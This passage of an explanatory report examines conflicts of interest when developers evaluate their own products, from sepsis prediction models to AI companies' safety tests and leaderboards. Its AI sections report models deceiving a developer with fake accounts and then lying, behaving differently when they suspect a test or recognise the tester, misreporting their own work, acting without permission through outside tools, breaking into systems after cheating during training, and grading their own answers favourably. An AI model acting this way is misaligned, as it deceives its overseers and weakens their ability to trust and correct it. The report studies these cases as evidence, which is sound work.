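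Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The findings on harms were too uncertain to show a difference.

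Lundh and colleagues checked whether sponsored studies were simply of lower quality. Reviewers usually rate a trial's risk of bias by asking, for example, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and followed all of them to the end. The journal version of the review, also called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports that sponsored and other studies did not differ on most of these ratings. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard ratings can't explain.

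The ratings cover how well researchers carried out a trial, but a company can gain an advantage before it starts by choosing a weak competitor or an easy group of patients. A more innocent explanation is that companies mainly pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. The review can't separate these explanations, but it shows that who paid for a trial is still relevant when the trial scores well on a quality checklist.

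### Leaving out designers' studies

Some reviewers now leave designers' studies out of their main results. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) counted only independent tests with more than 500 people and found AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.75. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) pooled only independent tests with at least 100 patients. Its averages for predicting violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 across four tools, which is consistent with the rough figure of 0.68 for outsiders' studies in the 2013 data.

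Ignoring studies by a tool's developers discards a lot of evidence. The sentencing review found 36 studies, and the 27 independent ones included only 30% of the 597,665 people. Two of the 11 tools, including one that British prisons and probation services use, had been tested only by their developers, so a reader who ignored those studies would know nothing about how well the two tools predict. Fazel and colleagues explain that government agencies pay for most of this research and often commission a tool's developers to do it. It seems better to report developers' studies separately, as Fazel and colleagues do in their supplementary results.

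Independent studies can also be poor. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of their 16 main results as at high risk of bias, though they say the rating method, which comes from medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found no study of such tools that had scored people first and then waited to see what they did. Researchers who already know who became violent can overrate a tool, whether or not they designed it.

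Reviewers may also have built tools themselves. Fazel disclosed in the 2023 review that he was on a team that built one for psychiatric patients. In the 2022 review, he and his co-authors compare the sentencing tools unfavourably with "better quality tools" such as OxRec, which predicts reoffending after prison and has an AUROC of 0.76. That figure comes from a paper in which Fazel and others developed and tested OxRec, so the paper wouldn't have qualified for the review's main analysis.

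## Academic medical centres that validate their own models

University of Michigan researchers had little to lose by reporting that Epic's sepsis model had done badly, because their hospital had bought the model. Many academic medical centres (hospitals where university staff treat patients and do research) build their own models. Such a hospital may test its model, decide whether to install it, use it on patients and own part of a company that sells it elsewhere. Three well-known sepsis models come from such centres: Sepsis Watch from Duke, TREWS from Johns Hopkins and COMPOSER from the University of California San Diego.

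### Five roles in one hospital

Sepsis Watch is a model that scores adults in the emergency department every hour. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke built it and shows that a hospital can have many interests in one model.

Duke developed the model. Its leaders assembled a team of statisticians, engineers and clinicians in 2016, and the model went live in November 2018. The work had taken more than two years and had strong support from senior management, so a poor result would have embarrassed many people.

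Duke was also, in effect, the buyer. Before it started, the team looked for an existing product and found no validated model for adults arriving in an emergency department. Vendors have since produced several. But a hospital that has built its own model would have to discard its staff's work to switch to a vendor's, so it has less reason to look for one.

A hospital that uses a model mostly benefits from its accuracy. An earlier alert system at Duke had worn staff out with false alarms without improving patients' outcomes, so clinical leaders wanted a high share of the new model's alerts to be correct. They also wanted to raise Duke University Hospital's poor score for completing a set of sepsis treatments on time. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, measures this, and the results were about to become public. The team chose a definition of sepsis aligned with Medicare's,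 which was practical but meant that a model could improve the hospital's public score without finding many cases that doctors would have missed.

The testers benefit if the model works, because a working model is easier to publish and build on, which helps their careers and their next grant application. A hospital or staff member who owns the model has much the same interest as a vendor, because they gain when other hospitals adopt it, through licence fees or a rise in the value of their shares.

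When a hospital builds its own model, its nurses still want accurate alerts, but the developers or their colleagues usually analyse the results. With a purchased model, the staff who deal with false alarms are separate from the developers and can complain in public. Building in-house does give the hospital a model trained on its own patients and developers who can fix it quickly.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

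Duke's researchers first tested the model on Duke's patients, in work that Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) published as *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The largest later test used patients from Summa Health, a non-profit hospital group in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran the model on records of 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021. About 3.4% of the visits involved sepsis. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four emergency departments, and the paper concludes that the model works well in a new place. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail by site:

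| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity, if 20% of alerts are correct | Alerts that are correct, if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.92 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton | 0.91 | 71% | 23% |
| Wadsworth | 0.93 | 61% | 20% |
| Green | 0.96 | 27% | 16% |

The department with the best AUROC had the least useful alerts. Many emergency patients are clearly not seriously ill, and ranking them low raises the AUROC, but nurses deal only with the patients at the top of the list.

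The study tested the model on new patients, but 11 of its 15 authors came from Duke, which had built the model. Three others came from a company called Cohere Med and one from Summa. Seven of the Duke authors had also co-written the 2020 account of how Duke built the model. Valan and colleagues declared with the preprint that five of the Duke authors had written software licensed to Cohere Med and other companies. All five also owned shares in another company, Clinetic. The declaration covers individuals, so it doesn't show what Duke might earn.

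The researchers also used Duke's definition of sepsis, under which a patient counts as septic only after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's inputs, such as antibiotics and lactate tests, may reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. This is the same label leakage that affected the first version of Epic's model. At Summa, the average warning came about four hours before the patient met the definition, but the researchers kept counting predictions after treatment began, so that figure doesn't show how far ahead of the doctors the model was.

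The alert counts in the preprint can't all be right. Valan and colleagues report 7 alerts a day at Akron City and 13 across the four departments, with 20% of alerts correct, which would mean fewer than three correct alerts a day. But Summa had more than nine sepsis cases a day, and the sensitivities in the table mean that the model caught six or seven of them, which would take more than 30 alerts. Elsewhere they give 29 alerts a day for Akron City alone, also with 20% correct, which fits much better. The mistake looks innocent, but it would matter to a hospital deciding how many nurses to assign.

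No team without ties to Duke appears to have published a test of Sepsis Watch. There was also little evidence on whether it helps patients. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, noted that five years after the launch, Duke had still not reported its effect on patients' outcomes. They work at UC San Diego and were presenting a rival model, but Valan and colleagues agree that only testing it in live use could measure its benefit.

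### TREWS and Bayesian Health

Johns Hopkins researchers developed TREWS, and the company Bayesian Health sells it. In 2026 the university announced that the system had cut hospital deaths by nearly 20%, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

The best-known evidence for a fall in deaths is a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues at five hospitals. According to Boussina and colleagues, patients in the study did better when a clinician confirmed the alert. They find the data "compelling" but point out that the study was not randomised. Clinicians' response to an alert depends on the patient and on how busy the ward is. If they are slower to confirm alerts for patients with several illnesses, those patients may die more often for reasons unrelated to the delay. The bias could also run the other way, because clinicians may respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients. Researchers can adjust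 for differences that appear in the records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't record.

The FDA cleared Bayesian's sepsis device, part of the TREWS system, in April 2026. The company's summary of its validation study, which the FDA (2026) published with the clearance, is less favourable than the announcements. The study covered 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. A computer first screened out patients with no sign of infection and organ damage, and doctors then reviewed the remaining records to decide who had had sepsis. They also checked a sample of the excluded records. This is a more careful way to identify cases than relying on billing codes, as Epic did for its first model.

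The results were as follows:

- The device flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis at about the right time, a sensitivity of 79.4%.
- It left 6,715 of the 7,499 other visits unflagged, a specificity of 89.5%.
- It produced 1,895 flags in total, of which 221 (11.7%) were correct.

The company's target, set before the study, was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%. With 233 cases, the device needed a measured sensitivity of about 85% to meet it. The actual interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, so the device missed the target. The FDA still cleared it, based on the "totality" of its performance. Part of the reasoning was that Bayesian's device monitors everyone, while the existing product used for comparison covers only patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. A flag is less likely to be correct in the wider group, where only 3% have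 sepsis.

The validation study didn't test whether the device gives an early warning, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The study also didn't measure deaths. When Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance, it called its technology "validated", which is true of the device's ability to flag sepsis but not of the claim that it saves lives. By the count in the FDA's documents, the device missed 48 cases, and a Bayesian executive said that "missing a single case is catastrophic" in a company statement quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

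Although the company supplied the evidence, outside review produced a public document showing that the company set a target and missed it. No comparable document exists for Sepsis Watch, because Duke's team worked with regulatory officials so that it would qualify as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device.

One outside team, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, has tried to transfer the forerunner of TREWS, a score for predicting septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure). Their paper, *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (2022), used intensive care data from the United States and from Utrecht in the Netherlands. It reports difficulties with the type of patient, the inputs and the definition of the outcome. A score built on one hospital's records may need measurements that another hospital takes at different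 times or not at all. The study suggests that such scores can be hard to transfer, but it didn't test the current product. No independent team appears to have repeated the study of deaths.

### COMPOSER in San Diego

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead and gives no prediction for patients too unlike those in its training data. In December 2022, UC San Diego turned on COMPOSER alerts for nurses in its two emergency departments. Boussina and colleagues then compared 1,152 sepsis patients from the following five months with 5,065 from the previous two years. They report that the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, which would mean 22 lives saved.

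All 11 authors worked at UC San Diego, including all four people who had introduced the model. However, the study's weaknesses are in its design, and any reader can see them.

Most of the 1.9-point reduction comes from a forecast. The death rate was 10.3% before the alerts and 9.5% afterwards, a drop of 0.8 points that could easily be due to chance. The researchers used a statistical model to predict that the rate would have been 11.4% without the alerts. A rise was plausible, because sepsis tends to kill more people in winter and the alerts ran from December to April. But nobody can check the forecast, because there was no group of patients treated without alerts over the same period. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

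There also seem to have been too few alerts to explain the number of lives saved. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 over the whole period. In earlier work, 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that held, the alerts reached about 225 patients with sepsis, a fifth of the total. At the expected death rate of 11.4%, about 26 of them would have died without the alerts, so saving 22 would have meant preventing nearly all of these deaths. The patients with alerts may have been much sicker than average, or more of the alerts may have been correct. But if deaths fell by that much, something other than individual alerts was probably part of the reason. The hospital had surveyed and trained its nurses beforehand and gave them frequent feedback afterwards, and Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general.

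That would still be a good result for San Diego's patients. It matters more to a hospital considering the software, because installing it would not also provide two years of preparation by an enthusiastic local team. Boussina and colleagues describe their hospital as having a major interest in sepsis and informatics, and they call for randomised trials at several centres.

Later research has used COMPOSER without repeating this test. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used its score to sort patients by how likely they were to have sepsis. In San Diego's own emergency departments, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* combined COMPOSER with a language model that evaluates other diagnoses when the score is uncertain. Both papers cite the 17% fall in deaths. That figure comes from one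 comparison at one centre, though a reader who sees it in three papers could mistake it for three findings.

### How many hospitals test their models

Duke, Johns Hopkins and San Diego at least tested their models and published the results, but many hospitals don't test the models they use. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health and her colleagues analysed a national survey and found that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias, meaning whether they work less well for some groups of patients. About one hospital in four was therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy on its own patients. The survey answers date from 2023, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test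 AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or built their own models, Healthcare Dive reports. Nong said in a University of Minnesota summary that richer hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy "off the shelf". About 79% of the hospitals that used models got some from the company that supplies their records system, and a little over half used some they developed themselves, according to MedTech Dive.

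In the survey, the hospitals most likely to test models are those that build them, which means they are judging their own work. Hospitals that only buy models would be more disinterested judges, but they test less. A rise in the share of hospitals that test therefore wouldn't necessarily mean more independent testing.

The survey answers may also overstate how much testing takes place. One person at each hospital answers for the whole institution, and nobody checks the answers. A quick comparison of predictions with outcomes and a year-long study could both count as an evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* used a strict definition for the 2024 survey, counting a hospital only if it had evaluated most or all of its predictive models, but even this definition doesn't specify who did the evaluating.

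The use of models has grown since 2023. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. The figure was 86% for hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% for independent ones. It was 90% for customers of the leading records company and 50% for other hospitals, which suggests that many hospitals adopt a model partly because it is already available. Use for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* bases the finding in its title on responses from 2,351 hospitals between April and October 2025. Generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes, is harder to test locally because a note has no single correct version to compare it with.

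### Taking the decision away from the developers

The simplest remedy is a hospital committee that decides whether a model goes live and doesn't include the people who built it. The developers would explain the model and answer questions but have no vote. Sendak and colleagues recommend some of what this requires, including a governance committee, an evaluation plan with targets set in advance, and partnerships with internal and external research groups. Duke arranged three such partnerships to evaluate Sepsis Watch.

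A committee would do the most good if it also chose the outcome and the measure of success before anyone saw the results. At San Diego, for example, it could have asked for the alerts to start in one emergency department several months before the other, to provide a comparison group. A committee that meets only after the analysis is finished can accept or reject the developers' figures, but it can't easily find out how a different definition of sepsis would have changed them.

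Members of such a committee still work for the same hospital and may have to face the developers in the next meeting. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers favoured their own side even when they gained nothing by it. Keeping the developers off the committee removes the strongest conflict of interest, but the members' loyalty to the hospital remains.

Loyalty matters more when the hospital itself stands to make money. An institutional conflict of interest arises when the hospital or university, or one of its senior officials, could gain from the result. Requiring individual researchers to declare their shares doesn't solve this, because everyone on the staff works for the institution with the conflict. A hospital could publish its licence income and shareholdings with each evaluation, and have another institution run the main test whenever it has a financial stake. Summa could have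 been the outside tester for Sepsis Watch if its own analysts had chosen the definition of sepsis and run the test. That would have taken time and money, which a hospital has little reason to spend on a model it doesn't yet use.

Hospitals could split the cost of testing models by sharing laboratories. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has promoted a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test models for hospitals. A small hospital could then get an outside evaluation without employing statisticians.

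The main objection is that the large centres and companies that build models are mostly the ones with enough data and expertise to run such laboratories. Duke and Johns Hopkins were among the coalition's founding members. If Duke's laboratory tested a Johns Hopkins model instead of one of its own, it would still know that Johns Hopkins might soon be judging Duke's. Both would also benefit from standards that suit large centres and are expensive for newcomers to meet. This is a serious weakness, though for an independent rural hospital the realistic alternative may be no test at all. Laboratories could limit the problem by publishing every result, including failures, and by letting hospitals that don't build models choose which outcomes to measure.

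A laboratory's accuracy figure also can't replace a local test, because accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

### Federal rules and payments in 2026

Federal device rules apply differently to these three systems. The FDA has a device category for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, and Bayesian had to supply evidence to get its system into that category. Sepsis Watch does a similar job at Duke, but its designers kept it out of device regulation by leaving the diagnosis to clinicians.

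Federal payments could also encourage adoption. Medicare sometimes pays hospitals extra for using a new technology, and Medical Device Network reported that the clearance could help Bayesian's device qualify for these payments from October 2026, with a decision due in August. Such payments help poorer hospitals afford new tools, but they also give hospitals a financial reason to install a product before they know how well it works on their own patients.

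After the sale, the developer again does much of the judging. The plan in the FDA's documents calls for tracking the device's performance in use over its lifetime, investigating any decline, and reporting to the hospitals that use it. The summary doesn't mention an outside body to do any of this.

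## What AI companies report about their models and what outsiders measure

When a company releases a general-purpose AI model, it usually publishes a report on how it tested the model. Few customers can run such tests themselves, so they rely on the report. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 of these release reports with the 248 later sources they had collected, most of them by outsiders. They looked at seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored the coverage of each topic for detail:

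| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the topic |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the model can show bias |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method |
| 3 | A result with enough detail for a reader to understand it and put it in context |

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. Outside papers must have been scored only on the topics they addressed, because a paper that studied only bias, in full detail, would average 0.43 if it got zeros for the other six topics. An outside paper also nearly always contains a result, because somebody chose to study its topic. Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers, and peer reviewers expect a description of the method.

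The developers' average of 0.77 probably includes results they published after release, because the paper's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports give an average of 0.56.

Still, companies leave a lot out. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Some of that fall came from new companies with thinner reports, but individual companies also reported less. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

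Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers about why this happens. One said that companies often run evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business measures or is required by regulation. The same person said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies don't report environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Others gave reasons that involve no conflict of interest, such as the lack of an agreed way to measure privacy or labour conditions. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each motive is, but they are unusually direct evidence that commercial interest affects what companies publish.

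The scores measure detail, not accuracy, so a thorough description of a badly designed test could score higher than a single sentence about a good one. The survey also excludes dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used or what it paid its data labellers.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

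A developer can also influence an independent test by choosing which results appear. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies advertise and journalists quote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test unreleased variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

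In the study's simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised a company's score by about 100 points. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%

of the votes against a model that would otherwise be an equal match.

Most of that gain can't be luck. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, the random error in its score is roughly 6 points, and picking the best of ten equally good variants would add only about 10 points. A gain of 100 requires variants that really differ in how much people like them, so a company that releases the best of ten is also releasing a better product. The leaderboard's organisers raised much the same objection to the simulation.

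A leaderboard score misleads people if the version tested isn't the one they can use. Meta entered an experimental version of a Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When the organisers added the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported in April 2025. The same kind of voters, with no stake in the result, judged both versions, so the difference in rank came from the models.

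Companies can also train their models on what Arena's users ask and prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a kind of overfitting, because the model learned what Arena's users like and may not have improved at anything else.

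Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their position gave them a reason to look for unfairness, but also a view of the site that most outsiders don't have.

### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch later confirmed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known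 about this access. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

In April 2025, the public release of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 10% on Epoch's own test. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher score OpenAI announced in December, because the two tests differed. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 and had probably let it work for longer on each problem, and Epoch had since enlarged the set of problems. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower figure, for less computing time, that was close to Epoch's.

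Epoch had withheld some solutions from OpenAI, which allows a better check on whether access helped. In January 2026, Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it didn't. The numbers are small, and the second group may have been easier, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, one would expect the opposite pattern.

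*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the figure as 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. Access to 28 of the 48 problems could explain a score of 58% at most, so unless OpenAI had access to a far larger share of the revised problems, GPT-6 Astra must have solved most of the others without having seen them.

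The episode damaged Epoch's standing as an outsider more than the accuracy of any score that researchers have since been able to check. For this benchmark, Epoch was closer to a contractor than to a third party, and readers could not have known this before the day OpenAI announced the first o3 result.

### Rivals and governments as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on both companies' public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own Claude models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. OpenAI reported that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. In a test of factual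 accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

Both companies therefore published some results that favoured a competitor. Each had a commercial reason to find fault with the other, but also knew that the other was about to publish. The exercise can't show how much either company favours itself when it works alone, because the two used different tests. To measure that, both would have to run the same test on the same model.

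A company's tests can make its own models look worse than other companies' models. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that the scenarios it uses to provoke bad behaviour often contain details tailored to the models it was working with. If another company's model fails less often, this may be because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Governments have less to gain from the result. Semafor reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from both companies engaged in "sustained, unsanctioned activity" directed at real people during its tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, set up fake accounts to persuade a human developer to add the code to a project, and then claimed that it had been an innocent mistake. Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that it should "basically never directly lie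 or actively deceive". The institute had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks, so some of this behavior followed instructions. The gap between Anthropic's description and what the institute observed is still large, though the description was a statement of intent and not a test result.

Outsiders rarely seem to repeat a company's safety tests exactly. More often, they run a different test or review the company's evidence, as the evaluation group METR did with Anthropic's 2026 risk report. A different test can reveal a problem the company missed, but it can't show whether the company's own figure was too favourable.

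### Models that recognise their testers

An AI model may behave differently depending on who is testing it or whether it suspects a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of transcripts from a 2025 automated assessment. Anthropic took this as an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, but concluded that it didn't undermine its judgment that the model was safe. That conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic was also deciding how much a weakness in its own test mattered.

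Models can also recognise individual people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address on the user's account. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this "user awareness" for Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI systems. They tested Claude with 280 users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. For each user, Claude predicted what it would do in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

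Claude was slightly more hesitant with well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Its responses shifted in the same direction, but less, with invented employees of the same organisations, so being a recognisable person mattered more than working for an AI company. The effects were largest with AI safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 percentage points. In a smaller comparison using her name, 22 of 24 models from six model families were less confident.

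Claude was more cautious in only some respects. It refused borderline requests about as often from well-known AI people as from anyone else, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's requests as suspicious. Its suspicion of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing the AI industry, was 14 points higher than average. A company that tests for misuse through its employees' accounts could therefore see slightly more or slightly less caution than the public does, depending on whose account it uses.

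For most in-house tests, shifts of one or two points are too small to change the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues also found no sign of the effect in trial runs of more clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model cheating. But testers would struggle to notice a larger effect, because Claude mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of its reasoning transcripts in the main experiments. Outside testers have the same problem, since several people on the list work for independent safety and evaluation organisations. Both groups could run the same test under many identities, including ordinary ones, and check that the results match.

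### Models that grade their makers' models

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers often use an AI model to grade them, and the grader is often one of their own. OpenAI built HealthBench, its medical benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In the first Kenyan study, GPT-4.1 rated OpenAI's technology more favourably than the doctors did.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how far models favour their own answers. They took eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen, and had each one answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

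self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 2. Because they all rank the same answer, a model doesn't score high just for writing good answers.

All eight models favoured their own work, ranking it an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did. For an answer that the others ranked exactly in the middle, that rise means beating 67% of its rivals instead of half. Giving the models explicit criteria didn't remove the effect, and telling them who had written each answer made it slightly smaller. The effect was about half as large in longer conversations with simulated patients.

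The models had no commercial motive, and hiding the names ruled out simple brand loyalty. A likelier explanation is that a model grades with the same assumptions and preferences that shaped its answer. If it wrongly rates a certain drug as the best treatment, it will recommend the drug and then give that recommendation a high mark. The study didn't compare the rankings with those of doctors, so it can't show which ranking was right when a model disagreed with the other seven. Even so, shared assumptions are a concern for safety testing, because the grader may miss the same faults as the tested model.

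Models used as graders may favour related models as well as themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which graders favoured models from the same family, though some warn that a simple comparison can mistake better answers for bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found self-preference in all of its main graders. Among Qwen-based models, 9 of 12 pairings showed a preference for a relative. Chance alone would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time, so the study's evidence for family preference is weaker than its evidence for self-preference.

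Self-preference doesn't always change the outcome of a comparison. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children, compared models using several graders, and the models' relative results stayed much the same except when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole grader. Gemini was also the grader that agreed least with human reviewers. CAREBench counts unacceptable responses, while Ansari and colleagues asked for a ranking of eight answers that may all have been good. A slight preference can easily decide which of two good answers ranks first, but it is less likely to make a dangerous answer look acceptable.

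The bias matters most when a company uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's, and less when it compares two versions of its own model, since both are likely to benefit. If all eight models in the medical study graded together, each would be favoured by one grader in eight, and the biases would largely cancel out. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from different model families, which any developer could set up without waiting for an outside evaluator.

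A grader may also favour its developer more directly. Zhong and colleagues cite recent work in which several models played down controversies involving their own developers. A company that asks its model to assess evidence about the company's conduct should expect some of that bias in the answer.

### Internal results that went against the company

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear recent case of a company withholding a model because of its own tests. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without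 asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

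Companies reported other unfavourable results that year. In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model had critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's account of the model's development. At the end of August, Anthropic revised its explanation of how Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, attributing the breaches partly to two alignment failures, in which the model had not behaved as its developers intended. Mint Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarises the experiment behind the revised explanation. Anthropic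 trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, and concluded that a lot of such practice can teach a model to carry out long series of harmful actions.

These cases show that companies do not always design their tests so that nothing fails. OpenAI's staff found faults in a model that was close to release, the managers heard about them, and the company acted. It also told the public what had gone wrong, which outsiders could not have discovered.

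Companies reveal much less about how often they shelve a model over safety. If ten of a company's models failed safety tests and it released nine and shelved one, it would look the same to outsiders as a company that had one model fail and shelved it. Zeff called the decision a "rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such cases could be rare because most models are safe enough, because the tests miss most problems, or because companies usually release models despite the problems they find. To tell which, outsiders would need a list of every model a company tested, the standard it had set beforehand and its decision in each case.

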